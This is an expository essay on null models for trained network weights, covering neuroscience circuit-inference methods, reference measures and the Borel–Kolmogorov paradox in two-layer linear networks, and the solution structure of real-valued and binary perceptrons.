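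The regression includes a small penalty on large values of n, which matters because the activity doesn't always determine even the conditional mean. In the two-state example, adding 3 to every n would change nothing, since positive and negative values of m are equally common and the extra contributions cancel. The penalty selects the version with nothing added. Maximising the entropy relative to a Gaussian centred on zero would give the same answer, so the penalty is consistent with the principle. But this answer comes from the choice of reference measure, and one centred on 3 would give a different answer.

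Connector copies the distribution of m from the fitted network rather than maximising its entropy. The abstract of the conference version of *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* accordingly describes the result as "maximally unbiased over unidentifiable components". Any clusters in the fitted values of m carry over to the result, whether or not the dynamics need them.

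### A test with four known cell types

To test the method, Kim and colleagues built an artificial network of 1,000 neurons with two latent variables and four attractors (stable states that the activity settles into). The neurons belonged to four cell types, each with its own Gaussian distribution of m and n. The true S was the identity matrix, so each component of n varied independently around its conditional mean with variance 1.

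Connector was compared with LINT, an existing method that trains a single low-rank network to match the activity. Eight LINT fits with different initial weights and training settings all reproduced the dynamics almost perfectly, but their values of n had different distributions. Three standard clustering measures did not reveal the four cell types in LINT's weights. Connector recovered both the distribution and the four types when S equaled its true value.

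A second comparison used silencing, which holds a neuron's activity at zero. After the researchers silenced one of the four types, the true network behaved roughly as if it had two attractors. Silencing one of the types Connector had found produced similar dynamics, but silencing one of the clusters from LINT did not. Silencing can reveal differences that don't appear in normal activity. In the coin-flip example, silencing either group erases the memory, but so does silencing a random half of the neurons, which would show that the groups have no special role.

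The comparison favours Connector because the true network satisfied its assumptions. The scatter of n was Gaussian and the same for all neurons, and Connector had the correct S, which nobody would know for a real brain. The test therefore gives good evidence that Connector can recover the conditional mean, which does not depend on S, but much less evidence about the scatter, because the researchers supplied the correct S.

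The same issue arises in a test on a network trained to make context-dependent decisions. LINT reproduced the network's activity but put too many values of n close to zero. Connector produced a range of solutions, one for each S, and the one with S = 1 approximately matched the true weights. But the researchers could tell which solution was right only by comparing it with those weights.

### Recordings from rat frontal cortex

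Kim and colleagues also applied Connector to recordings of 240 neurons in a rat's frontal cortex. The rat heard clicks from speakers on its left and right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Fitting a low-rank network directly to the spikes was hard, so the researchers first used FINDR, a more flexible model, to infer how the latent variables moved. They then trained a low-rank network to reproduce this movement in the absence of clicks, keeping FINDR's estimates of m.

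A network of 5,000 neurons drawn from Connector's distribution reproduced the movement almost exactly. The distribution was skewed and heavy-tailed, with several peaks. Clustering suggested at least two groups of neurons, which were harder to see in the weights of the fitted low-rank network. The balance of influence between the two groups shifted near the points where the average path of the latent variables turned. Earlier work had associated these turns with the rat committing to a decision. The researchers present the groups as hypotheses for future experiments and do not claim to have found one class of neurons that weighs evidence and another that commits to a choice.

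The main analysis sets S to 0, which makes n an exact function of the neuron's m and baseline. This is the least random Gaussian Connector could have used. However, repeating the analysis with the scatter set to 1.5 times the spread of the conditional means gave a similar division between the groups, so the grouping doesn't seem to depend on S being zero.

The small number of real neurons is a more serious concern. The clustering used 5,000 artificial neurons, but Connector learned their distribution from only 240 real ones. Drawing more artificial neurons adds no information about the rat, but it can make an accidental bump in the learned distribution look like a reliable cluster. Kim and colleagues warn that flows can overfit when there are few neurons, and suggest using a simpler mixture of Gaussians instead. The difference in sample size may also partly explain why the groups were clearer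 in Connector's output than in the fitted network.

### Activity as the constraint

Connector requires a network to reproduce recorded activity, which is a much stronger condition than performing the task. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fitted a distribution to the movement of the latent variables in the four-attractor network, without using the activity of individual neurons. The result still had the four attractors, but its values of m formed a single cluster, so the four cell types were not necessary for the four attractors. Connector had found four types because it also matches each neuron's responses.

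The neural activity of a trained animal may already reflect how it learned. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* describes artificial recurrent networks that learned the same delayed decision tasks and performed about equally well. Some developed oscillating activity, while others developed activity that rose or decayed steadily. If Connector received recordings from an oscillating network, it would find weights that produce oscillations, and the structure behind them would appear necessary for the task. A null model constrained only by the task would include both kinds of network and could show that oscillation is optional.

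The artefacts that Kim and colleagues separate from required structure therefore come from the researcher's fitting procedure. Any peculiarities of the animal's own learning remain, because they are part of the activity that the model has to match. That suits a neuroscientist who wants to know how this particular rat's brain works, but finding out which structure the task itself requires takes a different constraint.

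*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits small circuit models to neural responses and provides one way to compare the two constraints. As a control, the researchers shuffle the responses among trial conditions but keep the correct relation between input and output on every trial. Models fitted to the shuffled responses still perform the task accurately. If their connections resemble those fitted to the real responses, the task constraints may be enough to explain the connections, whereas a difference would show that the recorded activity constrains them further. This control is not a maximum-entropy model because its connections also depend on the fitting algorithm.

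### Drawing new networks from trained weights

When researchers have a trained network's weights, they can take constraints directly from them. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) used a resampling test that others had proposed. They trained a rank-one recurrent network on a task based on an experiment with rats. Each sound had a location and a pitch, and the context determined which of the two the rat should use to decide whether to respond.

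In this test, the researchers sort the trained neurons into clusters by their weights. They then measure the mean and covariance of the weights within each cluster, draw new neurons from Gaussians with those statistics, and check whether the resulting network can still do the task. Barbosa and colleagues needed at least three clusters for accuracy comparable to the trained network's. Two of the clusters each passed on one of the two features in the context where it mattered. The third provided negative feedback, which kept the output at zero when the correct response was to do nothing.

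Each Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for its mean and covariance, so the resampled networks form a null model whose constraints come from the trained weights. If they perform well, the means and covariances are sufficient for the task. The test can also show that a cluster is unnecessary. In the coin-flip example, a single Gaussian fitted to all the neurons keeps the conditional mean at 2m, so the resampled networks have the same two stable states without a second cluster.

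A network can pass the test even if the task does not require the preserved statistics. In the two-context feedforward network trained from tiny weights, the neurons active in both contexts contributed half of each input because they had learned first. Resampling a wide version of that network within each population would preserve this share, and the new networks would pass the test. Similarly, the poor performance with two clusters shows that two Gaussians cannot summarise these particular weights well enough, but a different network with two populations might still succeed. Barbosa and colleagues accordingly present their three populations as one solution to the task.

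They also looked for the same organisation in rats. In the model, the neurons that passed on a feature were less active before the sound in the context where that feature mattered. The researchers therefore sorted 130 neurons from the auditory cortex by their activity before the sound. In the location context 48 neurons were less active, and in the pitch context 36 were. Each group separated "go" from "no-go" sounds more strongly in the context where it was less active before the sound, and the difference between contexts was larger than in randomly relabelled groups (p = 0.03 for location and 0.004 for pitch). The remaining 46 neurons showed no such effect, and the researchers found no robust effect when they applied the same analysis to the prefrontal cortex.

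This is better evidence about the brain than the resampling test alone, because the prediction was about neurons that were not used to train the model. The resemblance between the rat and the network still has two possible explanations. The task may strongly favour such populations, or there may be several possible solutions and learning led both to the same one.

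## Two-layer linear networks and the choice of reference measure

In the feedforward network, the weight scale determined how much structure the null model predicted, and Connector's users had to choose a similar spread themselves. A network with two weights is enough to show where this dependence comes from. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so it computes f(x) = abx, and its task is to return the input unchanged. It does this perfectly whenever ab = 1, so the solution set is the curve b = 1/a, which includes both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1.

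### What gradient flow conserves

Take the loss L = ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and for this loss it follows

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

Let D = a² − b², which measures how unbalanced the two layers are. The two terms in its rate of change, 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt), cancel, so D keeps its starting value throughout training. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use this network as their first example of a conservation law and show that the law holds for any training data. They also confirm that several larger architectures have no independent conservation laws beyond the known ones. When matrices W₁ and W₂ replace a and b, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ (see the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, 2025).

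The starting point therefore determines which solution training reaches. From a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, D is 0.08 and the weights end at 1.02 and 0.98. From a = 3 and b = 0, they end at 3.02 and 0.33. Small initial weights always end up nearly equal, although the task doesn't require this.

Other features of training can make the weights equal. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies D by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which shrinks it slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few randomly chosen examples, has a stronger effect. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that it drives D to zero in this network when the training labels are noisy. With exact labels, the randomness in the steps vanishes as ab approaches 1, so D can stay nonzero.

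Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ, shrinks the imbalance as exp(−2λt), as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives for a wider class of models. On the solution curve, a² + b² equals √(D² + 4), so the balanced solutions also have the smallest norm. If a trained network has a ≈ b, the weights alone don't show whether small initial weights, noisy steps or weight decay produced the balance.

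### The null model at different weight scales

For the null model, let a and b be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s, and keep only the networks whose product ab lies within a small tolerance ε of 1. For a given a, this leaves b an interval of length 2ε/|a|. The share of networks near that a is therefore proportional to da/|a| times the Gaussian density at (a, 1/a). In terms of u = ln|a|, da/|a| is simply du, and a² + b² is 2cosh(2u), where cosh(y) = (eʸ + e⁻ʸ)/2. The density of u is then proportional to

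exp(−cosh(2u)/s²).

The Gibbs distribution with a very large β gives the same result, because the loss depends only on ab.

The table shows how widely D varies under this null model and how often D is as close to zero as it was in the network that ended at 1.02 and 0.98. The third column is for networks trained by gradient flow, starting from weights drawn at random from the reference measure.

| Weight scale s | Spread (standard deviation) of D, null model | Spread of D, trained networks | Null networks with D between −0.08 and 0.08 |
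| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 18 | 1.5% |

The trained network looks special at s = 1, where only 3.5% of null networks are as balanced, but ordinary at s = 0.1. As in the feedforward network, most solutions at a small weight scale have weights nearly as small as possible, and here those solutions are the balanced ones.

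It isn't obvious which s to use. The initial weights are 0.3 and 0.1, so their typical size is about 0.22, and with s set to that value, 14% of null networks are as balanced as the trained one. Setting s to 1, the typical size of the final weights, reduces this to 3.5%. Only the second result is below the usual 5% threshold, and I see no purely statistical reason to prefer that choice of s.

The third column differs from the second even though training started from the reference measure. Starting there reproduced the null model exactly in the network whose 10,000 weights had to add up to 1, but here each trained network keeps its initial D, and the spread of those values is 2s². At s = 0.1, trained networks are typically ten times closer to balance than null networks. A few dozen trained networks, but not a single one, would make this difference clear. At s = 3, trained networks are less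 balanced than the null model predicts. Each neuron hardly moved in the wide feedforward network with large weights, whereas here a single neuron has to make the whole correction.

### Two tolerances for one task

Networks with ab exactly equal to 1 have probability zero under the Gaussian, so the null model needs a tolerance. Suppose a researcher instead accepts a network when b is within ε of 1/a. As ε shrinks, the accepted networks approach the same curve. But b can now lie in an interval of length 2ε for every a, rather than 2ε/|a| as under the earlier condition, so the density over a gains a factor of |a|.

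At s = 1, |a| now exceeds |b| in 67% of the null networks, up from 50%, and D averages 1 instead of 0. Gradient flow treats the two weights alike, so training from the reference measure still gives 50%. The researcher might conclude that training favours small first-layer weights, even though the tolerance alone caused the difference. At s = 0.1 the effect nearly disappears (52%), because the Gaussian keeps a close to 1 or −1 anyway.

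This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Conditioning on an event of probability zero has no definite result until we specify which events of positive probability shrink towards it. *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1994), a draft book chapter, gives an example with two variables, x and y. The strip |y| < ε and the wedge |y| < ε|x| both shrink to the line y = 0, but the resulting densities of x differ by a factor of |x|, just as they do for the network.

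A more familiar case is a point that is equally likely to be anywhere on the surface of a globe. Restricting the point to a thin band around the equator gives a uniform distribution along the equator. Restricting it to a thin slice between two lines of longitude gives a distribution along the meridian that is densest at the equator and falls to zero at the poles, because the slice narrows there. The distributions differ even though both curves are great circles, which are equivalent by symmetry. Jaynes advises stating the limiting procedure explicitly.

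For a network, it makes sense to put the tolerance on ab because ab − 1 is the error in what the network computes. Any tolerance that depends only on the computed function gives the same limit, whether it bounds the error, its square or the logarithm of ab. Tolerances on the weights themselves generally give other limits. For instance, a researcher concerned about rounding errors might accept every pair of weights within a distance ε of the curve. At s = 1, D would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 instead of 2.4.

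### Why entropy needs a reference measure

The differential entropy of a continuous variable, −∫p(x) ln p(x) dx, depends on which variable describes the system. Suppose we know only that a network is a solution with a between 0.1 and 10. Maximising the differential entropy of a makes a uniform over this range, so a is larger than b in 91% of networks. But b has the same range and describes the same networks, and maximising its differential entropy instead makes b larger in 91% of them. If we use ln a, each weight is the larger one in 50% of networks.

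Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that differential entropy is simply the wrong formula. If one starts with the entropy of a discrete set of points and makes the points ever denser, the limit contains their density m(x):

−∫p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so the result no longer depends on the choice of variables. This is the relative entropy used for Wolf's die, with m as the reference measure. The difficulty is now in choosing m, as Jaynes acknowledged. With no constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution is m itself, so choosing m means deciding which distribution represents complete ignorance.

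His solution was to look for transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one. He argued that two problems with the same information should get the same probabilities. For example, someone who knows nothing about the scale σ of a measurement should be indifferent to a change of units. Only a density proportional to 1/σ stays the same under every such change.

### What the symmetries of a network settle

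The two-weight network has a transformation of this kind, since multiplying a by any positive number c and dividing b by c leaves the function unchanged. This adds ln c to u, so by Jaynes's argument, the density over u should be uniform. The tolerance on ab produces the same density if we leave out the Gaussian factor.

Because u runs from minus infinity to infinity, this density has an infinite total and cannot be a probability distribution. As the cutoff on u grows, the share of networks in any fixed range of D goes to zero, so every trained network looks unusually balanced. Ziyin and colleagues describe a dynamic version of this problem, in which D drifts without limit when they add independent noise to the weights during gradient descent. The Gaussian makes the total finite by favouring small weights, but this breaks the rescaling symmetry and introduces s.

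One could drop the rescaling symmetry on the grounds that initialisation and weight decay already treat large and small weights differently. The remaining symmetries are swapping a with b and reversing both signs. The swap symmetry rules out the tolerance on b, which favoured networks with a large a, but every value of s and many non-Gaussian distributions are consistent with both symmetries. Jaynes (1968) recognised that, in general, a group of transformations with fewer parameters than the problem only partly determines the distribution.

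Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, raises the deeper objection that the same symmetries can lead to different answers. He uses Bertrand's problem, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks an endpoint and a direction, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. Jaynes claimed that 1/2 is the only answer consistent with indifference to rotation, scale and position, and threw straws at a circle on the floor to confirm it.

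Drory shows that Jaynes's condition for indifference to position assumes the chords are made by throwing straws at a circle. Under other procedures, the same three symmetries give different equations, which can lead to any of the three classical answers. For weights, symmetry therefore cannot replace specifying how the random networks are generated. A standard initialisation scheme at least provides a definite procedure, though it is not guaranteed to represent ignorance.

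Another way to get a finite total is to count only the balanced solutions. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (Menon and Yu, 2025) does this for networks whose layers are square matrices. The balanced weight settings that compute a given function differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layers, so they have a finite volume, and the logarithm of that volume is an entropy. For two layers, the entropy is a constant plus ½ Σ ln(σᵢ + σⱼ), summed over pairs i < j, where the σ's are the function's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions). Functions that stretch their input more therefore have a larger volume of balanced weight settings. *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (Chen, Kotwal and Menon, 2025) combines this entropy with the loss and studies which functions the combination favours.

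This choice is mathematically elegant but poorly suited to testing whether training caused the balance. Menon and Yu restrict the weights in this way because gradient flow preserves balance. Every network in the resulting null model has D = 0, so a balanced trained network can never look unusual. In the two-weight example, the null model would contain only two networks, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

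### Hidden representations in larger linear networks

With more inputs and neurons, the freedom to rescale a and b becomes much larger. A two-layer linear network computes the hidden responses W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden responses but not the function. Such networks are far simpler than practical ones, but *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) found that they share some behaviour with nonlinear networks, including long plateaus followed by sudden improvement.

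In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly which hidden responses are possible. They describe these responses with a similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden responses to every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists often compare such matrices between brains and artificial networks. The table gives their four classes of solution.

| Class | Extra demand | Similarity matrix |
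| --- | --- | --- |
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden responses and output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

In one demonstration, a network must link items to their places in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden responses, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these responses has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, items close together in the hierarchy always have similar responses. The minimum-weight-norm solutions mix the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. The two classes of solutions are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

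This complicates comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random along the solution set while their function stayed the same. For general and least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function. A mismatch in hidden responses is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different functions, unless some other constraint has fixed the responses.

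Requiring robustness to noise in the weights fixes the similarity matrix, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. In the two-weight network, noise ξ in the input changes the output by ξ at every solution. Independent noise of variance σ² in each weight instead gives an average squared error of σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴, which for small σ is about 2σ² at a = b = 1 and 100σ² at a = 10 and b = 0.1. In the larger networks, Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise.

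This blurs the line between the task constraint and the reference measure. Suppose the task requires the two-weight network to work under weight noise, and a researcher builds the Gibbs distribution from the noise-averaged loss. The loss then contains the extra term ½σ²(a² + b²), which has the same form as the exponent of the Gaussian. The result is identical to the original Gibbs distribution with a smaller weight scale s′, where

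1/s′² = 1/s² + βσ².

With s = 1 and βσ² = 99, the new scale is 0.1. The balanced network that looked special now looks ordinary, this time because of what the task requires. If the weights really are noisy, as synapses in a brain are, the noise gives a reason, independent of the trained weights, to use a smaller scale.

Braun and colleagues do not put a distribution on the solutions, so their results concern which structure is forced. With a Gaussian reference measure, we can also determine which structure is typical. As s approaches zero, the null model concentrates on the minimum-weight-norm solutions, and the hidden similarities reflect the task. In a very wide network with large s, the first-layer weights remain almost random, so the hidden similarities follow those among the inputs, whatever the task. A similarity matrix that reflects the task can therefore be typical when s is small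 but exceptional when s is large.

Rotations of the hidden layer remain free in all four classes and leave the Gaussian reference measure unchanged, so no value of s favours particular hidden neurons. If the directions that matter for the task lined up with single neurons in many trained linear networks, the weight scale could not explain the alignment. A different reference measure might, because every non-Gaussian measure with independent weights lacks this symmetry. Transformers have a related rotation symmetry in their residual stream.

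Nonlinear networks have fewer exact symmetries, but their hidden responses are still very flexible. Braun and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 rectified linear neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. They also altered trained networks in ways that preserved the output exactly, for instance by rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Under weight noise, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. This agrees with the linear theory, but the experiment covers only a few kinds of alteration, and nobody has an exact description of all the solutions of such a network.

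## Perceptrons: all solutions compared with those that algorithms find

Unlike the null model for the two-weight network, the null model for a perceptron doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of weight scale or tolerance. A perceptron is the simplest artificial neuron that classifies its inputs. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In the standard problem, it must reproduce the randomly chosen labels of P random input patterns. The ratio α = P/N is called the load.

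Doubling every weight leaves the sign of each sum unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. A Gaussian reference measure makes all directions equally likely at any weight scale, so the choice of scale has no effect. The tolerance is also unnecessary, because each pattern rules out only half of the directions and the set of solutions still has positive probability.

### Gardner's volume

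In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner showed how to calculate the fraction of all weight settings that classify every pattern correctly. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) derives her result by a second method and writes the reference measure explicitly as a product of one factor per weight, so the same calculation covers both real-valued weights and weights restricted to +1 or −1. Mézard follows Gardner and Derrida's version, which starts from the Gibbs distribution with the number of misclassified patterns as the loss. As β grows, the Gibbs distribution approaches the uniform distribution over the solutions.

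That uniform distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution under exact constraints. Its entropy is the logarithm of the volume of the solution set, so Gardner's volume measures how much the weights can vary while still solving the task.

The average share of weight directions that classify all P patterns correctly is exactly 2⁻ᴾ, but a few unusually easy sets of patterns dominate this average. Gardner instead averaged the logarithm of the share, which gives the value for a typical set. The typical share reaches zero at the capacity, α = P/N = 2. Thomas Cover had found the same limit in 1965 by counting the regions into which the patterns divide the space of weights. When P = 2N, exactly half of all possible labellings have a solution.

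As the load rises, the solutions also move closer together. With no patterns, two typical solutions are random directions at right angles to each other. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) reports that at a load of 0.85 their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 0.5, or 60 degrees. At capacity the angle shrinks to zero. The set of solutions is convex, so it has no separate pieces in which an algorithm could get stuck, and good algorithms can find solutions all the way up to capacity. Close to capacity, even different algorithms must return nearly the same weights.

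At lower loads, the solution an algorithm finds can differ more from a typical one. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, slowly turns the weights towards the solution with the largest margin, the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest pattern. In units where a random pattern lies at a typical distance of 1, Gardner's theory puts the largest possible margin at 0.47 for a load of 1 and at 0.07 for a load of 1.8. In a typical solution at load 1, about half of the patterns are closer to the boundary than 0.47. The margins would therefore distinguish a network trained for a long time in this way from a typical solution, but less clearly as the load approached 2.

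### Weight distributions near capacity

Researchers examine the histogram of the weights more often than the margins. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recounts what statistical mechanics predicts for this histogram near capacity. Unconstrained weights should have a Gaussian histogram. If no weight may be negative, many weights should be exactly zero and the rest should follow half of a Gaussian.

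The null model's prediction of Gaussian weights is a poor test of training. When the inputs are Gaussian, rotating all the patterns together gives an equally probable set. Gradient descent started from zero has no preferred direction, so its solution rotates with the patterns and is equally likely to point in any direction. With many weights, such a vector has a Gaussian histogram at any load. A trained perceptron's weight histogram can therefore match the null model even when its margins are far from the model's prediction.

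Sign constraints break the rotation symmetry. Mézard adds one weight to a large perceptron and calculates the net pull of the patterns on it. Across weights, this pull is Gaussian with mean zero. Near capacity, each weight has almost no freedom left, so its pull determines its value. If weights cannot be negative, the half with a negative pull are exactly zero, and the others form the half-Gaussian.

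Zhong and colleagues calculated how many patterns a perceptron can store when its weights must have a given histogram. Scale the weights so that their mean square is 1, and pair them in rank order with draws x from a standard Gaussian. The capacity is then

α = 2 (average of wx)².

For a distribution of zeros plus a half-Gaussian, w = √2 max(x, 0). The average of wx is 1/√2, so the capacity is 1. The table lists this case and three others.

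| Histogram of the weights | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 2 |
| Uniform over an interval centred on zero | 1.91 |
| Half zeros, half a half-Gaussian | 1 |
| Log-normal, all positive (standard deviation of ln w = 1) | 0.74 |

No other histogram of non-negative weights supports a higher load than zeros plus a half-Gaussian. Solutions at low load typically have this histogram, but at a load of 0.5 there are also rare solutions with log-normal weights. At 0.9 there are none, and at capacity, a load of 1, every solution must have the zeros and the half-Gaussian.

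Below capacity, the training algorithm can determine the distribution of the weights. Zhong and colleagues built an algorithm that alternates between gradient steps on the task and steps that move the weights towards a prescribed distribution, and it reliably found solutions with that distribution. Measured synaptic strengths, for example in the auditory cortex of mice, tend to be log-normally distributed. On this theory, a log-normal distribution reduces capacity, so it cannot be explained by storing as many patterns as possible, but it could be explained by a learning rule like exponentiated gradient.

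### A comparison with cortex

In *Is cortical connectivity optimized for storing information?*, Brunel (2016) compared a sign-constrained null model with real connections. The model is a network of excitatory neurons that stores as many patterns of activity as it can, with a margin against noise. If the two connections between a pair of neurons don't constrain each other, each neuron is a separate perceptron that must predict its own activity from that of the others.

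In such a network, a large fraction of connections are exactly zero. Pairs of neurons that connect in both directions are more common than in a random network, and their synapses are stronger on average than those of pairs connected one way. Brunel found that all these features agree quantitatively with the available data on cortex, and concluded that cortical connectivity may be optimised for storing many memories robustly. Two-way pairs are more common because when two neurons are often active in the same patterns, those patterns strengthen the connection in each direction.

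The agreement on two-way pairs is more informative than the zeros alone, because connections could be sparse for many reasons besides storage, including the resources needed to build them. But a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons active at the same time would also produce an excess of two-way pairs, even far from capacity. Brunel's comparison therefore shows that near-optimal storage would be enough to explain both findings, but it doesn't exclude other explanations. The log-normal strengths are some evidence against near-optimal storage, because a half-Gaussian has too few very strong synapses.

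### Weights of plus or minus one

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the reference measure is uniform over the 2ᴺ possible settings, and the difficulty with entropy for continuous variables does not arise. This null model requires the fewest choices of any considered so far, so a misfit should be easy to interpret.

The capacity must be at most 1, since an average of 2ᴺ⁻ᴾ settings fit all P patterns. An earlier calculation had given 4/π, or about 1.27, which is above this limit. The formula of Zhong and colleagues gives the same wrong value, and they note that their theory fails very close to the binary case. Krauth and Mézard instead located the capacity at the load where the logarithm of the number of solutions falls to zero, and predicted a value of about 0.83. Mathematicians proved them right more than three decades later, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary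 perceptron models*.

Few solutions remain at capacity, but they are scattered, unlike those with real-valued weights, which close in on each other. In Krauth and Mézard's calculation, two typical solutions at capacity have an overlap of only 0.56, which means they differ in 22% of their weights. The argument that every algorithm must end up in nearly the same place therefore no longer applies.

Typical solutions are also isolated. In 2014, Huang and Kabashima calculated how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one, where distance is the number of weights that differ. They concluded that no other solution lies closer than some fixed fraction of N.

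A rough estimate makes this plausible. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns with Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums have a spread of about 100. Flipping one weight changes each sum by about 2, which puts around 32 patterns on the wrong side. The chance that a flip misclassifies no patterns is about 10⁻¹⁴, and there are only 10,000 weights to try. Flipping k weights misclassifies about √k times as many patterns, while the number of ways to choose the k weights grows much faster, so other solutions do appear, but only at distances proportional to N.

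The first rigorous proofs of isolation were for the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant in which every sum must stay between −κ√N and κ√N for some constant κ. Flipping the sign of every weight turns one solution into another, and this symmetry keeps the number of solutions close to its average. Perkins and Xu proved isolation by adding the constraints one at a time, and Abbe, Li and Sly proved it by finding the limiting distribution of the number of solutions. In the standard perceptron, the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average, and neither proof works.

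Gong and Li settled the standard case in October 2026. They let the number of patterns vary at random so that different kinds of constraint are independent, which meant they did not need to know how much the number of solutions fluctuates. At every positive load, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within a distance δN, for some positive constants c and δ.

### The solutions that algorithms reach

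*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares such a landscape to a golf course, because the solutions are isolated and nothing nearby guides a search towards them. Many simple learning algorithms find solutions quickly, even though one would expect any search to fail. Monte Carlo methods designed to sample from a Gibbs distribution do get stuck.

Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2015. Besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions packed with solutions, and the algorithms find solutions in these regions. The regions hold a vanishing share of all solutions, so a calculation dominated by typical solutions misses them. In their densest parts, for finite N, nearly every setting of the weights is a solution.

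*Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) points out that the solutions found by algorithms also have different margins from those calculated for typical solutions. When the labels come from a second perceptron instead of being random, the error rate on new patterns differs too.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture. At low load, both versions of the perceptron have a rare connected cluster of solutions that stretches almost from one end of the space to the other, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. One can move between solutions in the cluster by flipping one weight at a time, without misclassifying any pattern along the way.

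Algorithms have been proven to find solutions only at loads well below capacity. In 1998 Kim and Roche gave an algorithm based on repeated majority votes that works up to a load of 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou raised this to 0.1 in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024). In 2026 Jo and Lee reached 0.327 with an online algorithm, which fixes the weights one at a time and never revises them, and showed that no online algorithm can get beyond 0.367. Above 0.327, solutions exist up to a load of 0.833, but nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm can find them. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) discusses the idea that algorithms begin to fail when the structure of the dense regions changes, which would tie the algorithmic limit to rare solutions rather than typical ones.

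None of this excludes an algorithm that finds isolated solutions, but two results from 2026 show that large classes of algorithms cannot do so reliably. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.842. If such an algorithm almost always finds some solution, the probability that this solution is isolated goes to zero. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable in this sense.

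In outline, Gong and colleagues argue that a stable algorithm cannot always find isolated solutions. If it did, then after a small change to the patterns, its new solution would be close to the old one and would again be the only solution nearby. The neighbourhood of the old solution would then have to contain exactly one solution almost every time, but they show that the number cannot be that predictable.

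Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, prove that at every load, the probability that an online algorithm finds an isolated solution goes to zero, even with unlimited computing time. When only a few weights are left to set, at most one choice of them gives an isolated solution. The algorithm would have to set each one correctly before seeing the inputs that belong to the later ones. Jo and Lee's algorithm is online, so the solutions it finds are almost never typical.

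### Reachability as a cause of misfit

Suppose a researcher trains a binary perceptron at a load of 0.1 and finds that many of its weights can be flipped individually without causing an error. Under the null model, this essentially never happens. The mismatch reflects the difference between the solutions that exist and those that a practical search can reach. It is not specific to the researcher's training algorithm, because other efficient algorithms would produce it as well.

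The researcher could also make the opposite mistake of inferring that a task requires a structure because very different algorithms all arrive at it. In the binary perceptron, such algorithms all find solutions with a property that almost no solution has. Likewise, we can't conclude that a task requires certain populations of neurons just because the rats and the recurrent network had them in common.

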